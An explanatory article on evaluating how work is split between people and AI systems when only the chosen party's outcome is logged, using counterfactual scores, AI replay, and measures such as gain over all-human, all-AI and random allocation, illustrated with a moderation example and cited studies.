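# Evaluating delegation between people and AI when only the chosen party's outcome is observed

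## What a delegation record shows and what it leaves out

Many organisations now divide similar work between people and AI systems. A social media company sends some reported posts to an AI model and the rest to human moderators. An insurer lets software settle some claims and passes others to its adjusters, and a hospital may split its scans between a model and its doctors. Either a person or the AI handles each item, and the other usually never sees it. Evaluating this delegation means asking whether the items went to the party that would have handled them better. The usual evidence is a log of who handled each item and how well that party did, but the log doesn't show how well the other party would have done.

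In the moderation team's case, users report posts, and an allocator decides whether the AI or a moderator will rule on each reported post (an item). The allocator might be a shift supervisor, moderators who pick from a queue, or a routing program that compares a confidence score with a threshold. Items that go to the AI are delegated items, and items that stay with the moderators are retained items. (Machine-learning papers often start from the AI's side and call the retained items "deferred".) The delegation record is the resulting log, which lists each item, the party that handled it and that party's score, for instance 1 for a correct ruling and 0 for a wrong one.

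Public figures on moderation tend to score one party on the items it received. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to report the accuracy and error rate of their automated moderation, as the European Commission explains. TikTok reported that automated systems acted on 93.8% of violating content before any person had looked at it, and that later checks confirmed 97.6% of those decisions, according to Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million*. That high score doesn't show how human moderators would have ruled on the same posts, and it covers only enforcement, so it leaves out posts that the system wrongly left up. At Meta, the comparison between people and AI is itself in dispute. Employees told the *Guardian* in November 2026 that the company's AI moderation kept taking down posts it should have left up, while Meta answered that its latest AI systems make 13%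 fewer mistakes than humans when enforcing against violating content. Dupré (2026), in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, quotes both sides. Meta did not specify in the quoted statement whether the people and the AI had judged the same posts, and the meaning of the 13% depends on that.

### Two potential scores for every item

Statisticians handle questions of this sort by giving each item two scores from the outset. Write *A* for the score the AI would get on an item and *H* for the score the person would get. Let *D* be 1 if the item goes to the AI and 0 if it stays with the person. Both *A* and *H* belong to the item whether or not anyone ever observes them, and they are called its potential scores. The score in the record, *Y*, is then

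*Y* = *D* × *A* + (1 − *D*) × *H*.

For a delegated item, *D* is 1, so *Y* equals *A* and the person's score drops out of the formula, just as the AI's score does for a retained item. The answer that the party not chosen would have given is the item's counterfactual answer. *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems* (Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues, 2025) took this notation from medical and policy evaluation, where researchers can observe a patient's outcome with a drug or without it, but not both.

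The notation assumes that an item's two scores do not depend on which party handles the other items. If moderators had to handle 50% more posts, they might tire, which would lower *H* for every post. The arithmetic below does not account for this.

Suppose the record covers 1,000 posts. The AI handled 600 of them and ruled correctly on 540, or 90%. Moderators handled the other 400 and ruled correctly on 320, or 80%. Overall, 860 rulings were correct, or 86%. The table shows two ways to fill in the unobserved outcomes.

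| | In the record | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI on the 600 delegated posts | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| People on the 400 retained posts | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| People on the 600 delegated posts | missing | 95% | 80% |
| AI on the 400 retained posts | missing | 85% | 50% |
| Accuracy of the actual allocation | 86% | 86% | 86% |
| Accuracy if people did everything | unknown | 89% | 80% |
| Accuracy if the AI did everything | unknown | 88% | 74% |
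| Accuracy with the two groups swapped | unknown | 91% | 68% |

In world 1 the allocator gave each group of posts to the party that was less accurate on it. Swapping the two groups would have raised accuracy to 91%, and giving every post to either the moderators or the AI would also have been an improvement. In world 2 the allocator did well. Moderators kept the posts on which the AI does no better than a coin toss, and splitting the posts this way is six points more accurate than using people alone and twelve points more accurate than using the AI alone.

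Both worlds are plausible. The retained posts may have been long videos, in which tired moderators miss a few seconds that a machine would catch (world 1), or posts in a dialect that the AI reads badly (world 2). The record is identical in both cases, so a manager can't conclude from the AI's 90% and the people's 80% that the AI is the better party and should have more of the work. Giving it all of the work would raise accuracy by two points in world 1 and lower it by twelve in world 2.

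More extreme worlds than these two are also consistent with the log. Without further assumptions, moderators could have ruled correctly on anywhere from none to all of the 600 delegated posts, so the accuracy of people working alone could be anything from 32% to 92%. For the AI alone, the range is 54% to 94%. The actual accuracy of 86% lies inside both ranges. With a million posts at the same rates, the ranges would be exactly as wide, because the log would still not show how the party not chosen would have ruled on each post.

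In *Learning What to Skip*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove a similar result for a related problem. They study chains of language-model components (a planner, two solvers, a verifier and a summariser) and ask whether the result would have been as good without one of them. Logs of complete runs contain only the reward of the full chain. For any such log, they construct two possible worlds that fit it perfectly, one in which skipping the component would have preserved the reward on every task and another in which skipping it would have lowered the reward on some tasks. The log alone therefore cannot show whether the component was needed. The result holds when there is no intervention record and no structural assumption linking the unseen rewards to the seen ones. With delegation records, someone can likewise deliberately obtain some of the missing scores or assume something about how they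 relate to the recorded ones.

When researchers obtain the missing scores, they may find that a different arrangement would have done better than the one in use. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"*, consider workflows in which a person and an AI work together on a task, so the log contains neither the person's solo result nor the AI's. They reanalysed six clinical settings for which all three results existed. In every one, clinicians with AI assistance did better than clinicians alone and worse than the model alone. A hospital that logged only the assisted results could not have made either comparison.

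### The other answer, the correct label and the consequence

The 1,000-post example depends on someone knowing which rulings were right. Often nobody does, and this gap is separate from the one in the table.

The table is about the other party's answer. If a moderator removes a post that the AI never processed, no AI ruling on that post exists.

A record can also lack the correct label. Suppose the AI leaves a reported post up and nobody appeals. The log then shows the AI's decision but not whether it was correct. Having a moderator rule on the post as well would add a second decision, but there would still be no correct label to check either one against. Even when a label exists, it may be only approximate. Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023) point out in *Ground(less) Truth* that moderators reason about the "toxicity" of a comment, which no dataset contains directly. Datasets contain proxies,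 such as the ratings of hired annotators, and a party can match the proxy while misjudging the toxicity.

The third gap is the outcome of a decision that nobody made. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls working with a company that made very small loans and wanted to know whether an AI would decide on applications better than its human loan officers. Where an officer had granted a loan that the AI would have refused, the repayment data showed who was right. Where an officer had refused a loan that the AI would have granted, there was no repayment data because there was no loan. The officer's decision and the AI's were both known in that case, but no panel of experts could have supplied the outcome, because the loan was never made. Statisticians call this the problem of selective labels.

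The way to find a missing outcome depends on the task. A second party can redo an item and a reviewer can grade a ruling, but a lender can learn whether a borrower repays only by making the loan.

### Replaying the AI

When a person handled an item, the AI's missing answer is often easy to get by running the AI on that item afterwards. This is replay, which D'Amour calls backtesting and counts among the key differences between an AI that decides alone and a system in which a person decides. Anyone with access to the AI can run it on a case that a person decided long ago, and usually knows exactly which inputs it receives. Nobody can do the same with a loan officer, whose judgement may also have rested on what D'Amour calls "intangibles", things that never entered the file. Guerdan and colleagues give the examples of a physician who may have had a test result in real time that the model's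 data lacked, and a social worker who may have weighed something a caller said on the phone.

An evaluator can also ask a person to do an old item now. Khosravi and Huo call this a human-only replay, in which a senior engineer redoes a task independently or a clinician reads a case without assistance. They count the expert time this takes, and the computing and tool use that replaying the AI takes. But "replay" is better kept for the AI, because rerunning a stored model on a stored input comes close to reproducing the answer the model would have given. A moderator asked to rule on last March's post gives a new answer, may remember the case or have heard how it ended, and is not working through that day's queue. The new answer can be good evidence of what people do with posts of that kind, but it is not the ruling that the moderator on duty would have made.

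Palomba and colleagues organise their method around this difference. In their first scenario, the AI's answers are available for every item, including those it passed to people. Their example is a platform that automates most of its moderation and hands a small part to humans. The evaluator can then subtract one party's score from the other's for each item people handled. In the second scenario, the AI's answers exist only for the items it handled, because calling the model is expensive, has side effects or would expose sensitive data. A hospital that lets a model take over some of its doctors' patients also belongs here, however cheap the model is to run, because the hospital lacks the doctors' diagnoses of the patients the model took and no one can generate them afterwards.

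Their experiments show how much the first scenario can reveal. On a hate-speech dataset, people were about 2 percentage points more accurate than the model overall. When the system sent people only 10% of the items, their lead on those items was about 29.5 points, so the system was choosing well. On a set of galaxy images, whenever the system sent more than about 30% of the images to people, they did worse on them than the model would have. An ordinary delegation record would have included the people's score on those images but would not have shown that the model would have done better.

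Replaying the AI on the 400 retained posts fills in one of the two missing rows. Suppose it gets 200 right. The AI alone would then have reached 74% on the full 1,000 posts, and leaving those 400 with the moderators gained 120 correct rulings. Replay can therefore establish whether the AI should have had more of the work, but not whether it should have had the 600 posts it got, because that depends on the moderators' missing answers. If moderators would have scored 80% on those 600, people alone would have reached 80% overall and delegation added six points. If moderators would have scored 95%, people alone would have reached 89% and delegation lowered accuracy by three points.

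### What a faithful replay needs

The replayed model has to be the version that would have answered at the time. Providers offer many models both as dated snapshots and under a moving name, which they redirect to newer versions. *LLM Code Smells* (2026) lists reliance on the moving name among the recurring faults in software built on language models, because behaviour can then change without anyone editing the code. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, compared successive releases of open models and found that updates which raised average accuracy still broke some answers that had been correct. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, the older versions had solved between 43 and 125 of the problems in the comparison, depending on the model, and each newer version failed on 10 to 17 of those. Replay with the current version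 is a sensible way to assess whether to delegate more from now on, but it doesn't show whether last year's allocation was right, because that version was not available then.

Using a dated snapshot guards against changes to the model, though perhaps not completely. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) describes an experiment from May 2026 that the researchers repeated in June with the same protocol and the same dated snapshot of GPT-4o. An effect that was large in May was zero in all eight June runs. The researchers attribute this to a silent update by the provider, which is an inference from a single case. A team that expects to need replay could avoid this problem by running the AI on a sample of retained items on the day and storing its answers.

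Even an unchanged model may give different answers to the same input. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) had two OpenAI models choose the better of two responses to each of 29 tasks, 50 times per task. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the same model's majority verdict, and using the models' least random setting reduced the inconsistency but did not remove it. Yagubyan chose closely matched responses and shuffled their order, so reruns of an ordinary item with a fixed input are probably more consistent. This randomness matters little when estimating the AI's average over 400 posts, since one run per post still gives an unbiased estimate. It matters more for a claim about one particular post, because a single replay shows only one of the answers the model might give.

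The inputs have to match as well. The AI should get the post as it stood when the report came in, with the same surrounding thread, written policy and instructions, and nothing that arrived later. This is easy to get wrong because a closed ticket often carries the moderator's note, and an AI that reads the note during replay is no longer answering by itself. Matching the inputs is even harder for work in several steps, because each action changes what the AI would have seen next.

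Finally, replay needs a correct label that does not depend on who handled the item. If nobody reviewed the retained posts and the file records each moderator's ruling as the correct label, the moderators score 100% by construction, and the AI's score is its rate of agreement with them. In world 1, moderators are actually right on 80% of the retained posts and the AI on 85%. Because each post is either removed or kept, the two agree when both are right or both are wrong. If their mistakes are independent, this happens on 71% of posts (0.80 × 0.85 = 0.68, plus 0.20 × 0.15 = 0.03). The AI therefore scores 29 points below the moderators, although it is more accurate than they are.

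Some tasks do not have this problem. The nutritional content of a meal, an example from Guerdan and colleagues, is the same whoever estimates it. In other tasks, the decision itself affects what anyone can later observe. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) assume that an outcome may depend on the judge's decision, but not on whether the judge had an algorithm's advice when making it. That assumption is reasonable in their setting, but it still leaves some outcomes unknown. In their trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, judges chose between requiring cash bail and releasing people on a signature, and a fixed formula produced a recommendation for every case. In 943 of the hearings, the judge did not see the recommendation, and judge and formula disagreed in 284 of these. In 195 of the disagreements, the judge chose release on a signature and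 the formula recommended cash bail, so the person's later conduct could be used to assess both answers. In the other 89, the judge required cash bail and the formula recommended release on a signature. Replay immediately gives the formula's answer in those 89 cases, but nobody knows how those people would have behaved if the judge had released them on a signature.

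## The quantities that measure how good an allocation was

Even if the moderation team knew all four group averages in the 1,000-post example, including the two missing from its record, it would still have to decide what to compare the actual accuracy of 86% with. It could use the accuracy expected if moderators had handled every post, or if the AI had. It could also use the accuracy expected from a lottery, or from a perfect allocator that always picks a party who will get the post right when there is one. These comparisons give different numbers, and some need more of the missing data than others.

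In the formulas below, E is the average over all items, E₁ the average over delegated items and E₀ the average over retained items. The share of items delegated to the AI is *p*, which is 0.6 in the example. As before, *A* and *H* are the AI's and the person's scores on an item, and *Y* is the score of whichever party handled it.

### One party doing all the work

The effect on the delegated items is the AI's average score on them minus the score people would have had:

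effect on the delegated items = E₁[*A* − *H*].

It is 90 − 95 = −5 percentage points in world 1 and 90 − 80 = +10 points in world 2. The retained items have a matching effect, with the sign turned round so that a positive number again favours the allocator's choice:

effect of keeping the retained items = E₀[*H* − *A*].

This is 80 − 85 = −5 points in world 1 and 80 − 50 = +30 points in world 2.

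To find what the whole operation gained over people doing everything, subtract E[*H*] from E[*Y*]. On retained posts *Y* and *H* are the same score, so they cancel and only the delegated posts contribute:

gain over all-human work = E[*Y*] − E[*H*] = *p* × E₁[*A* − *H*].

That gives 0.6 × (−5) = −3 points in world 1 and 0.6 × 10 = +6 in world 2. In the comparison with the AI doing everything, the delegated posts cancel instead:

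gain over all-AI work = E[*Y*] − E[*A*] = (1 − *p*) × E₀[*H* − *A*],

which is −2 points in world 1 and +12 in world 2.

An operation can pass one of these tests and fail the other, as the AI-assisted clinicians in Khosravi and Huo's reanalysis did. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, reserve the word "synergy" for a combination that is more accurate than both the person alone and the AI alone. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, also use the better of the two solo scores as their baseline. Both papers are about people who see the AI's recommendation before they decide, but the test uses only three accuracies and also applies to delegation. World 2 passes it by six points, since the better solo score is the moderators' 80%, and World 1 fails it by three.

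### Random allocation with the same shares

Beating all-human work doesn't show that the allocator chose well. Suppose the AI were ten points more accurate than moderators on every kind of post. If an allocator delegated 600 posts at random, the effect on the delegated items would be +10 points and the gain over all-human work would be +6, the same as in world 2.

Imai and Li (2019), in *Experimental Evaluation of Individualized Treatment Rules*, therefore compare a rule for assigning treatments with a lottery that treats the same proportion of people. They call the difference the population average prescriptive effect. For delegation it is

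gain over random allocation = E[*Y*] − *p* × E[*A*] − (1 − *p*) × E[*H*].

In world 1, a lottery that gave the AI 60% of posts would reach 0.6 × 88 + 0.4 × 89 = 88.4%, so the actual allocation lost 2.4 points by choosing. In world 2, the lottery would reach 0.6 × 74 + 0.4 × 80 = 76.4%, and the allocator gained 9.6. Substituting the two earlier identities gives a more revealing form:

gain over random allocation = *p*(1 − *p*) × (E₁[*A* − *H*] + E₀[*H* − *A*]).

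World 2 gives 0.24 × (10 + 30) = 9.6. For the allocator with the hat, the effects are +10 and −10, and the gain is zero.

Imai and Li use an example with two rules, one of which treats 80% of people and the other 20%. In an invented moderation example with the same shares, the AI alone is 90% accurate and people alone are 70% accurate. An allocator that delegates 80% of posts to the AI and reaches 84% accuracy does worse than choosing the same share of posts at random, which would reach 86%. An allocator that delegates 20% and reaches 78% does better than random choice, which would reach 74%. The first allocator is more accurate than the second only because it uses the AI more.

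Holding the share constant makes most sense when something else fixes it, such as the number of moderators on shift. Imai and Li also assume that the treatment helps on average, and note that otherwise the best random rule would treat nobody. Delegating to the AI does not meet that assumption here, because in both worlds people are more accurate than the AI over the full 1,000 posts. If the team could delegate nothing, all-human work would be a harder standard than the lottery, and the figures to report would be −3 and +6.

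The table collects the five measures, in percentage points.

| Measure | Formula | World 1 | World 2 | Missing average it needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect on the delegated items | E₁[*A* − *H*] | −5 | +10 | People on delegated posts |
| Effect of keeping the retained items | E₀[*H* − *A*] | −5 | +30 | AI on retained posts |
| Gain over all-human work | E[*Y*] − E[*H*] | −3 | +6 | People on delegated posts |
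| Gain over all-AI work | E[*Y*] − E[*A*] | −2 | +12 | AI on retained posts |
| Gain over random allocation | E[*Y*] − *p*E[*A*] − (1 − *p*)E[*H*] | −2.4 | +9.6 | Both |

### What replaying the AI identifies

Replay gives the AI's average on the retained posts, and so the two measures that need only that average. Palomba and colleagues set out the argument formally, but their terms can mislead anyone who thinks of delegation as handing work to an AI, because they call the retained items "deferred". Their main quantity, the average treatment effect on the deferred, is E₀[*H* − *A*], the effect of keeping the retained items. In world 2 it is +30 points. A manager who reported this as the benefit of giving posts to the AI would be describing the wrong posts. The benefit on the posts the AI received is +10 points, which replay cannot measure.

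Replay gives the difference *H* − *A* for each retained item that has a correct label: +1 if only the person was right, −1 if only the AI was right, and 0 otherwise. Averaging these differences over the retained items gives the effect. (Without replay, their method recovers the effect only for items near the routing threshold.)

Instead of the effect, evaluations of such systems usually report the team's accuracy minus the accuracy of the AI alone. Palomba and colleagues prove that this difference equals the effect multiplied by the share of items sent to people. On every item the AI handled, the team's answer is the AI's answer, so those items add nothing to the difference. The difference is therefore the sum of *H* − *A* over the items sent to people, divided by the number of all items. The effect is the same sum divided by only the number of items sent to people. In world 2 the sum is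 120 posts, so the difference is 12 percentage points (120 of 1,000) and the effect is 30 percentage points (120 of 400).

The usual figure can therefore make good selection look trivial when people handle few items. For example, people were 29.5 points more accurate than the AI on the hate-speech texts they received, but this raised the whole system's accuracy by only three points, from 87.8% to 90.8%, because they received about 10% of the texts. Dividing 3.0 by 0.10 gives 30, and rounding can explain the difference from 29.5. An auditor who has no item-level answers from the AI can use the same division to calculate people's lead on the items they received, given the team's accuracy, the AI's accuracy on all the items and the share sent to people.

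Palomba and colleagues applied this to seven methods of deciding what to defer, on one synthetic and four real datasets. They report results by coverage, the share of items the AI answers. At 90% coverage, the effect on cifar10h, a set of images in ten categories, was about 26.5 points. This figure and the one for hate speech are for the most accurate system on each dataset. The effect depended heavily on the method. On cifar10h, six of the seven methods had effects between about 19 and 32 points at that coverage, but with the seventh, Differentiable Triage, people did no better than the method's model on the images passed to them.

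The exception among the datasets was galaxyzoo, the set of galaxy images, on which people were about ten points less accurate than the model overall. At 90% coverage the estimated effect was still positive, at 9.6 points. It was not significant after the researchers corrected for the several hundred hypotheses they tested, and they conclude that passing images to people would not improve on full automation. That conclusion is too strong, because only about 200 test images went to people at this coverage. The reported *p*-value of 0.036 implies an uncorrected 95% interval of about 1 to 19 points, so the benefit could be negligible or large.

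Replay also gives the same average for any subgroup of the retained items. On a set of chest X-rays, at 80% coverage, the effect was about 20.9 points overall and 26.2 points for male patients. For female patients it was smaller and indistinguishable from zero, perhaps partly because of the small number of images.

### Loss on individual items

All the measures so far are averages of differences, and the average of a difference is the difference of two averages. The team could learn the AI's accuracy from one random sample of delegated posts and the moderators' accuracy from another, and subtract. The loss against the best choice for each item cannot be split up like this. It is

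per-item loss = E[max(*A*, *H*)] − E[*Y*],

where max(*A*, *H*) is the higher of the two scores. When scores are only right or wrong, the loss is the proportion of posts on which the chosen party was wrong and the other would have been right. It thus depends on how often exactly one party is right, and that in turn depends on whether the two parties fail on the same posts.

In an example from Kallus's *What's the Harm?* (2022), half of one random sample of a website's users click on an old design, and half of another click on a new one. The new design may make no difference to anyone, or it may get clicks from everyone who would not have clicked before and lose them from everyone who would have. The paper proves that, except in degenerate cases, no amount of such data can show which is true. *Bounds on Distributional Treatment Effect Parameters using Panel Data* (2020) attributes the difficulty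 to the joint distribution of the two outcomes, which remains unknown even after random assignment.

The averages still limit the range of the best possible total. Of the 600 delegated posts in world 2, the AI is right on 540 and moderators would be right on 480. If all 480 are among the AI's 540, moderators would be right on none of the posts the AI got wrong, and the best possible total is 540. If moderators would instead be right on all 60 posts the AI got wrong and on 420 of the rest, the best possible total is 600.

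On the 400 retained posts, moderators are right on 320 and the AI would be right on 200. The best possible allocation of these posts would get between 320 and 400 right. The total is 320 if the moderators are also right on every post the AI would get right, and 400 if the AI would be right on all 80 posts the moderators get wrong.

Together, the best possible accuracy lies anywhere from (540 + 320) / 1,000 = 86% to (600 + 400) / 1,000 = 100%. The per-item loss lies anywhere from 0 to 14 points. In general, if the AI is right on a fraction *a* of a group and people on a fraction *h*, and both are right on a fraction *b*, then at least one is right on *a* + *h* − *b*. The overlap *b* can't exceed the smaller of *a* and *h*, and it can't fall below *a* + *h* − 1 or below zero. So

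max(*a*, *h*) ≤ share with at least one party right ≤ min(1, *a* + *h*).

Every value in this range is possible, so no other analysis of the same averages can narrow it. In World 1, the range is 91% to 100%, which means a loss of 5 to 14 points. The loss is at least 5 points because swapping the two groups would have gained that much.

Assuming that the parties' mistakes are independent within each group would give a single best possible accuracy for world 2, 94.8%. Moderators would correctly answer 48 of the 60 posts the AI gets wrong, and the AI would correctly answer 40 of the 80 posts moderators get wrong. But both parties may get a badly worded post wrong, which would make the true figure lower. Measuring how often their mistakes coincide requires having both parties answer the same posts.

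Dividing the posts more finely can narrow the range for the best possible accuracy. If the team knew only that the AI alone would score 74% and people alone 80%, the best possible accuracy could be anything from 80% to 100%. At 80%, the AI would never be right where people are wrong, so no allocation could achieve synergy. Knowing the averages separately for delegated and retained posts raises the lower limit to 86%. Galanter, Carone and colleagues (2022), in *Can the potential benefit of individualizing treatment be assessed*, make the same division for treatments of depression. They calculate exactly what doctors could gain by choosing the better treatment for each group of patients, and put bounds on what a perfect choice for each patient would add.

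Suppose half of the 400 retained posts in world 2 contain a reclaimed slur, which the policy allows but the AI nearly always removes. The AI is right on 10% of these 200 posts and 90% of the other 200, while moderators are right on 80% of both, so the group averages are the same as before. At least one party is right on 80% to 90% of the posts with slurs and 90% to 100% of the others, for a total of 340 to 380 posts instead of 320 to 400. The overall range narrows to between 88% and 98%.

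### What an allocator could have known

Per-item loss, even if known exactly, would be a harsh way to grade an allocator, because the allocator has to choose before either party has answered. Suppose that on a given post the AI and the moderator each have a 50% chance of being right, independently. There is a 75% chance that at least one of them is right, but whichever one the allocator chooses has only a 50% chance of being right.

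Chen (2026), in *What Does a Routing Oracle Measure Under Stochastic Decoding?*, measured this gap for 11 open language models, using 30 stored answers from each model to every question. For each question, Chen compared the chance that at least one model is right, assuming independent answers, with the success rate of the best model on that question. The difference averaged 0.4 points on GSM8K (school maths problems), 3.5 on the harder MATH-500 and 5.1 on GPQA-Diamond (advanced science questions). An allocator that picks one model in advance could not gain those points, even if it knew every model's success rate on every question.

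Real allocators have far less information than that. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (Shihab, Al Ahsan and Swaqeeb, 2026) studies routing among eight small language models and distinguishes the best single model, the best choice possible from what the router can observe, and the best choice in hindsight. On four benchmarks, the best choice in hindsight beat the best single model by 9.7 to 30.7 points. The strongest router that chose before seeing any answers gained only 1.4 to 2.6 points over the best single model, or 7.5% to 14.4% of that lead. *The Routing Plateau* (2026) found that 21 routing methods had similar accuracy, far below the hindsight figure. These routers chose among AI models, and the proportions may differ when one of the parties is a person. Shihab and colleagues also stress that a router's failure doesn't prove the questions contained no useful information, since a better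 router might have found some.

A fairer standard is the best allocation possible with the information the allocator had. If the allocator can tell certain kinds of post apart, it does best by sending each kind to the party with the higher average on that kind. This standard needs only averages, so it avoids the problem with per-item loss. In the example with slurs, the standard is 88%, which is reached by leaving the 200 posts with slurs to moderators and sending the other 800 to the AI.

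Guo and colleagues divide the shortfall from such a standard into two parts. Reliance loss comes from giving the AI too large or too small a share of the work, and discrimination loss comes from giving it the wrong items for a share of that size. They calculate the share over items on which the person and the AI disagree, which requires both answers. A delegation record has only one, so an evaluator can use the AI's share of all items instead.

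In the example with slurs, the allocator reached 86% and the standard is 88%. No other choice of 600 posts would have beaten 86%, so the whole two-point shortfall is reliance loss. The allocator picked suitable posts for the AI but too few of them. In world 1, an allocator that could tell the two groups apart would have swapped them and reached 91%, five points more than the actual allocator. The best choice of exactly 600 posts for the AI would have been the 400 that the actual allocator kept and 200 of the rest, which would have reached 90%. So one point of the shortfall is reliance loss, and the other four are discrimination loss.

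### Which measure for which decision

A company deciding whether to keep its system should compare it with whatever would replace it. It should use the gain over all-human work if all posts would go back to moderators, and the gain over all-AI work if the AI would handle them all. A company might accept world 1's three-point loss in accuracy against all-human work if the AI saved enough money. The formulas can include these savings if *A* and *H* are scores minus the cost of each party's work. Shihab and colleagues also make this adjustment for routing among models.

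To decide which posts to reassign, the team would need the effect of delegation on each kind of post it could move, because the average over all delegated posts can hide differences between them. World 2's 10-point gain could consist of a 20-point gain on 450 posts and a 20-point loss on the other 150. Returning those 150 to moderators would then add 30 correct rulings, raising overall accuracy by three points, even though delegation as a whole was worthwhile.

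The allocator's gain over random allocation shows whether its choices beat chance, and its shortfall from the best allocation possible with its information shows how much it could have improved. If management fixed the share at 60%, the allocator is responsible only for the discrimination loss, which is four of the five points lost in world 1 and neither of the two lost in the example with slurs. A supervisor who was free to set the share is also responsible for the reliance loss.

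## Why the items each party handled are not comparable

Each of the five measures needs at least one average that is missing from the record. The obvious substitute, the matching average from the other group of items, can be wrong whenever one group is harder than the other, and most allocators divide the items in a way that makes one group harder. For example, moderators ruled correctly on 80% of the posts they kept. If they would also have been right on 80% of the posts the AI handled, as in world 2, delegation gained ten points on those posts. In world 1, they would have been right on 95% of those posts, so delegation lost five points.

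### Comparing like with like

An evaluator can do better by comparing posts of the same kind. Suppose the 1,000 posts divide as follows.

| | Delegated | AI correct | Retained | People correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text posts | 500 | 465 (93%) | 100 | 95 (95%) |
| Videos | 100 | 75 (75%) | 300 | 225 (75%) |
| All posts | 600 | 540 (90%) | 400 | 320 (80%) |

The AI's overall accuracy is ten points higher only because it received most of the text posts, which both parties judge more accurately than videos. People are two points more accurate than the AI on text and equally accurate on videos. Assuming moderators would have been as accurate on the delegated posts as on retained posts of the same format, they would have got 0.95 × 500 + 0.75 × 100 = 550 of the 600 right, ten more than the AI did.

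That "if" rests on two assumptions. Let *X* stand for an item's recorded features (here only its format), and let *e*(*x*) be the assignment probability, the chance that an item with features *x* goes to the AI. Exchangeability is the assumption that

(*A*, *H*) ⊥ *D* | *X*,

where ⊥ means "is independent of" and the bar means "given". Among items with the same recorded features, who handled an item has nothing to do with how well either party would do on it. Overlap is the assumption that

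0 < *e*(*x*) < 1 for every *x* that occurs,

so items of every kind have some chance of going to either party. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) calls exchangeability "ignorability", and other authors call it "unconfoundedness". When both assumptions hold, the evaluator can compute the missing average:

E₁[*H*] = sum over *x* of (share of delegated items with features *x*) × (people's average on retained items with features *x*).

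Reweighting the retained items by their assignment probabilities leads to the same quantity.

Estimating the effect on the delegated items requires weaker assumptions. *H* must be unrelated to *D* among similar items, but *A* need not be, because the record already contains the AI's scores on the delegated items. Every kind of delegated item must have some retained counterparts, but there can be other kinds that people always keep. If moderators had kept every video, the evaluator could still estimate the effect on the delegated posts, which would all be text. The evaluator could not say how the AI would have done alone, because the record would contain no AI rulings on videos.

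We can check overlap by counting how many items of each kind went to each party, but we can't check exchangeability this way because it depends on the answers the other party would have given. Recording more features makes exchangeability more believable, but *A First Course in Causal Inference* explains that it also makes overlap less plausible, because the added features help predict the allocator's choice.

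### A routing program and a supervisor

A program might compute a confidence score from a post's recorded features and send the post to the AI if the score is high enough. Among posts with the same features, the program always makes the same choice, or chooses at random if its designers built in some randomness. Within such a group, the choice can't depend on how well either party would do on a particular post, so exchangeability holds by construction.

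It holds even if the moderator later uses information the program never had. For example, a moderator may recognise a local politician in a video and so rule correctly on a post that would puzzle others. That knowledge raises *H*, but the program couldn't have used it to decide who handled the post.

The guarantee holds only if the log contains everything the program used to assign each post, the log shows when engineers changed the model or the threshold, and nobody can override the program. The confidence score is enough if the program used nothing else. If moderators can pull posts out of the AI's queue, people are again choosing who handles some of the posts.

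A program without randomness also has no overlap. Every value of *e*(*x*) is 0 or 1, so no delegated post has the same features as a retained one. Without replay, Palomba and colleagues could therefore estimate an effect only near the threshold.

A supervisor who looks at each post before assigning it creates the opposite problem. Among posts that look identical in the log, some go to the person and others to the AI, so there is plenty of overlap. But whatever made the supervisor treat them differently is missing from the log, and it may also predict who would get them right. Gao and Yin (2023), in *Confounding-Robust Deferral Policy Learning*, similarly consider the assumption of no hidden influences defensible where an organisation fully controlled the algorithm that made past choices, but rarely true where people made them.

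An example shows how much a supervisor's hunch can distort the comparison. Suppose 200 videos have identical log entries, but half are clear to anyone who watches for two seconds and half are ambiguous. A supervisor who watches each video for two seconds can tell the two groups apart using information that isn't in the log.

| | 100 clear videos | 100 ambiguous videos |
|---|---|---|
| Sent to the AI | 80 | 20 |
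| Kept by people | 20 | 80 |
| AI's accuracy | 85% | 55% |
| People's accuracy | 95% | 65% |

The AI is right on 79 of its 100 videos and people are right on 71 of theirs. An evaluator who compares these logged rates would conclude that the AI is eight points better on videos like these, although people are ten points better on both sorts of video. If the supervisor had assigned each video by coin toss, people would have averaged 80% and the AI 70%, and the comparison would have correctly shown people ten points ahead.

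*Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024) offers evidence that people can see differences between cases that an algorithm misses. It groups patients whom an algorithm cannot tell apart and finds that physicians' judgement still adds value in some of the groups. The study concerns decisions to hospitalise or discharge, but a physician who can tell such patients apart could also use that ability to choose which ones to pass to a model.

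The items can still be comparable when a human allocates them. If a supervisor sends posts to the AI whenever more than 50 are waiting, the choice depends on the length of the queue, which has little to do with any one post. If moderators also make more mistakes when the queue is long, the log needs to include its length.

### Hard items, dull items and the AI's weak spots

The supervisor's videos are an example of experts keeping the hard items. People score 71% on their videos because they took most of the ambiguous ones, and a manager who compared raw accuracy would penalise them for taking harder work. Recording each item's difficulty would solve this, but not if someone rates it after finishing the item, because the rating may then reflect how the work went.

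Boredom is harder to reason about. Suppose an accountant gives the AI whichever invoices look dull. Dull invoices are probably easy, in which case the accountant's score on the interesting ones understates how well the accountant would have done on the dull ones. But people also make careless mistakes when bored, and *H* is the score the accountant would really have got, lapses included. The accountant's score on the interesting invoices might therefore be too low or too high as a substitute, and nothing in the record shows which. (The same preferences can distort a randomised trial if developers withhold some tasks from it.)

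An allocator who knows the AI's weak spots may distort the comparison less. In world 2, the retained posts are in a dialect that the AI reads badly but moderators read as well as any other. The AI would score 90% on the delegated posts and 50% on the retained ones, while people would score 80% on both. *H* is therefore unrelated to the choice, and the raw difference of ten points is the true effect on the delegated posts. However, assuming that the AI would also score 90% on the retained posts would be wrong by 40 points, and replay would reveal the error.

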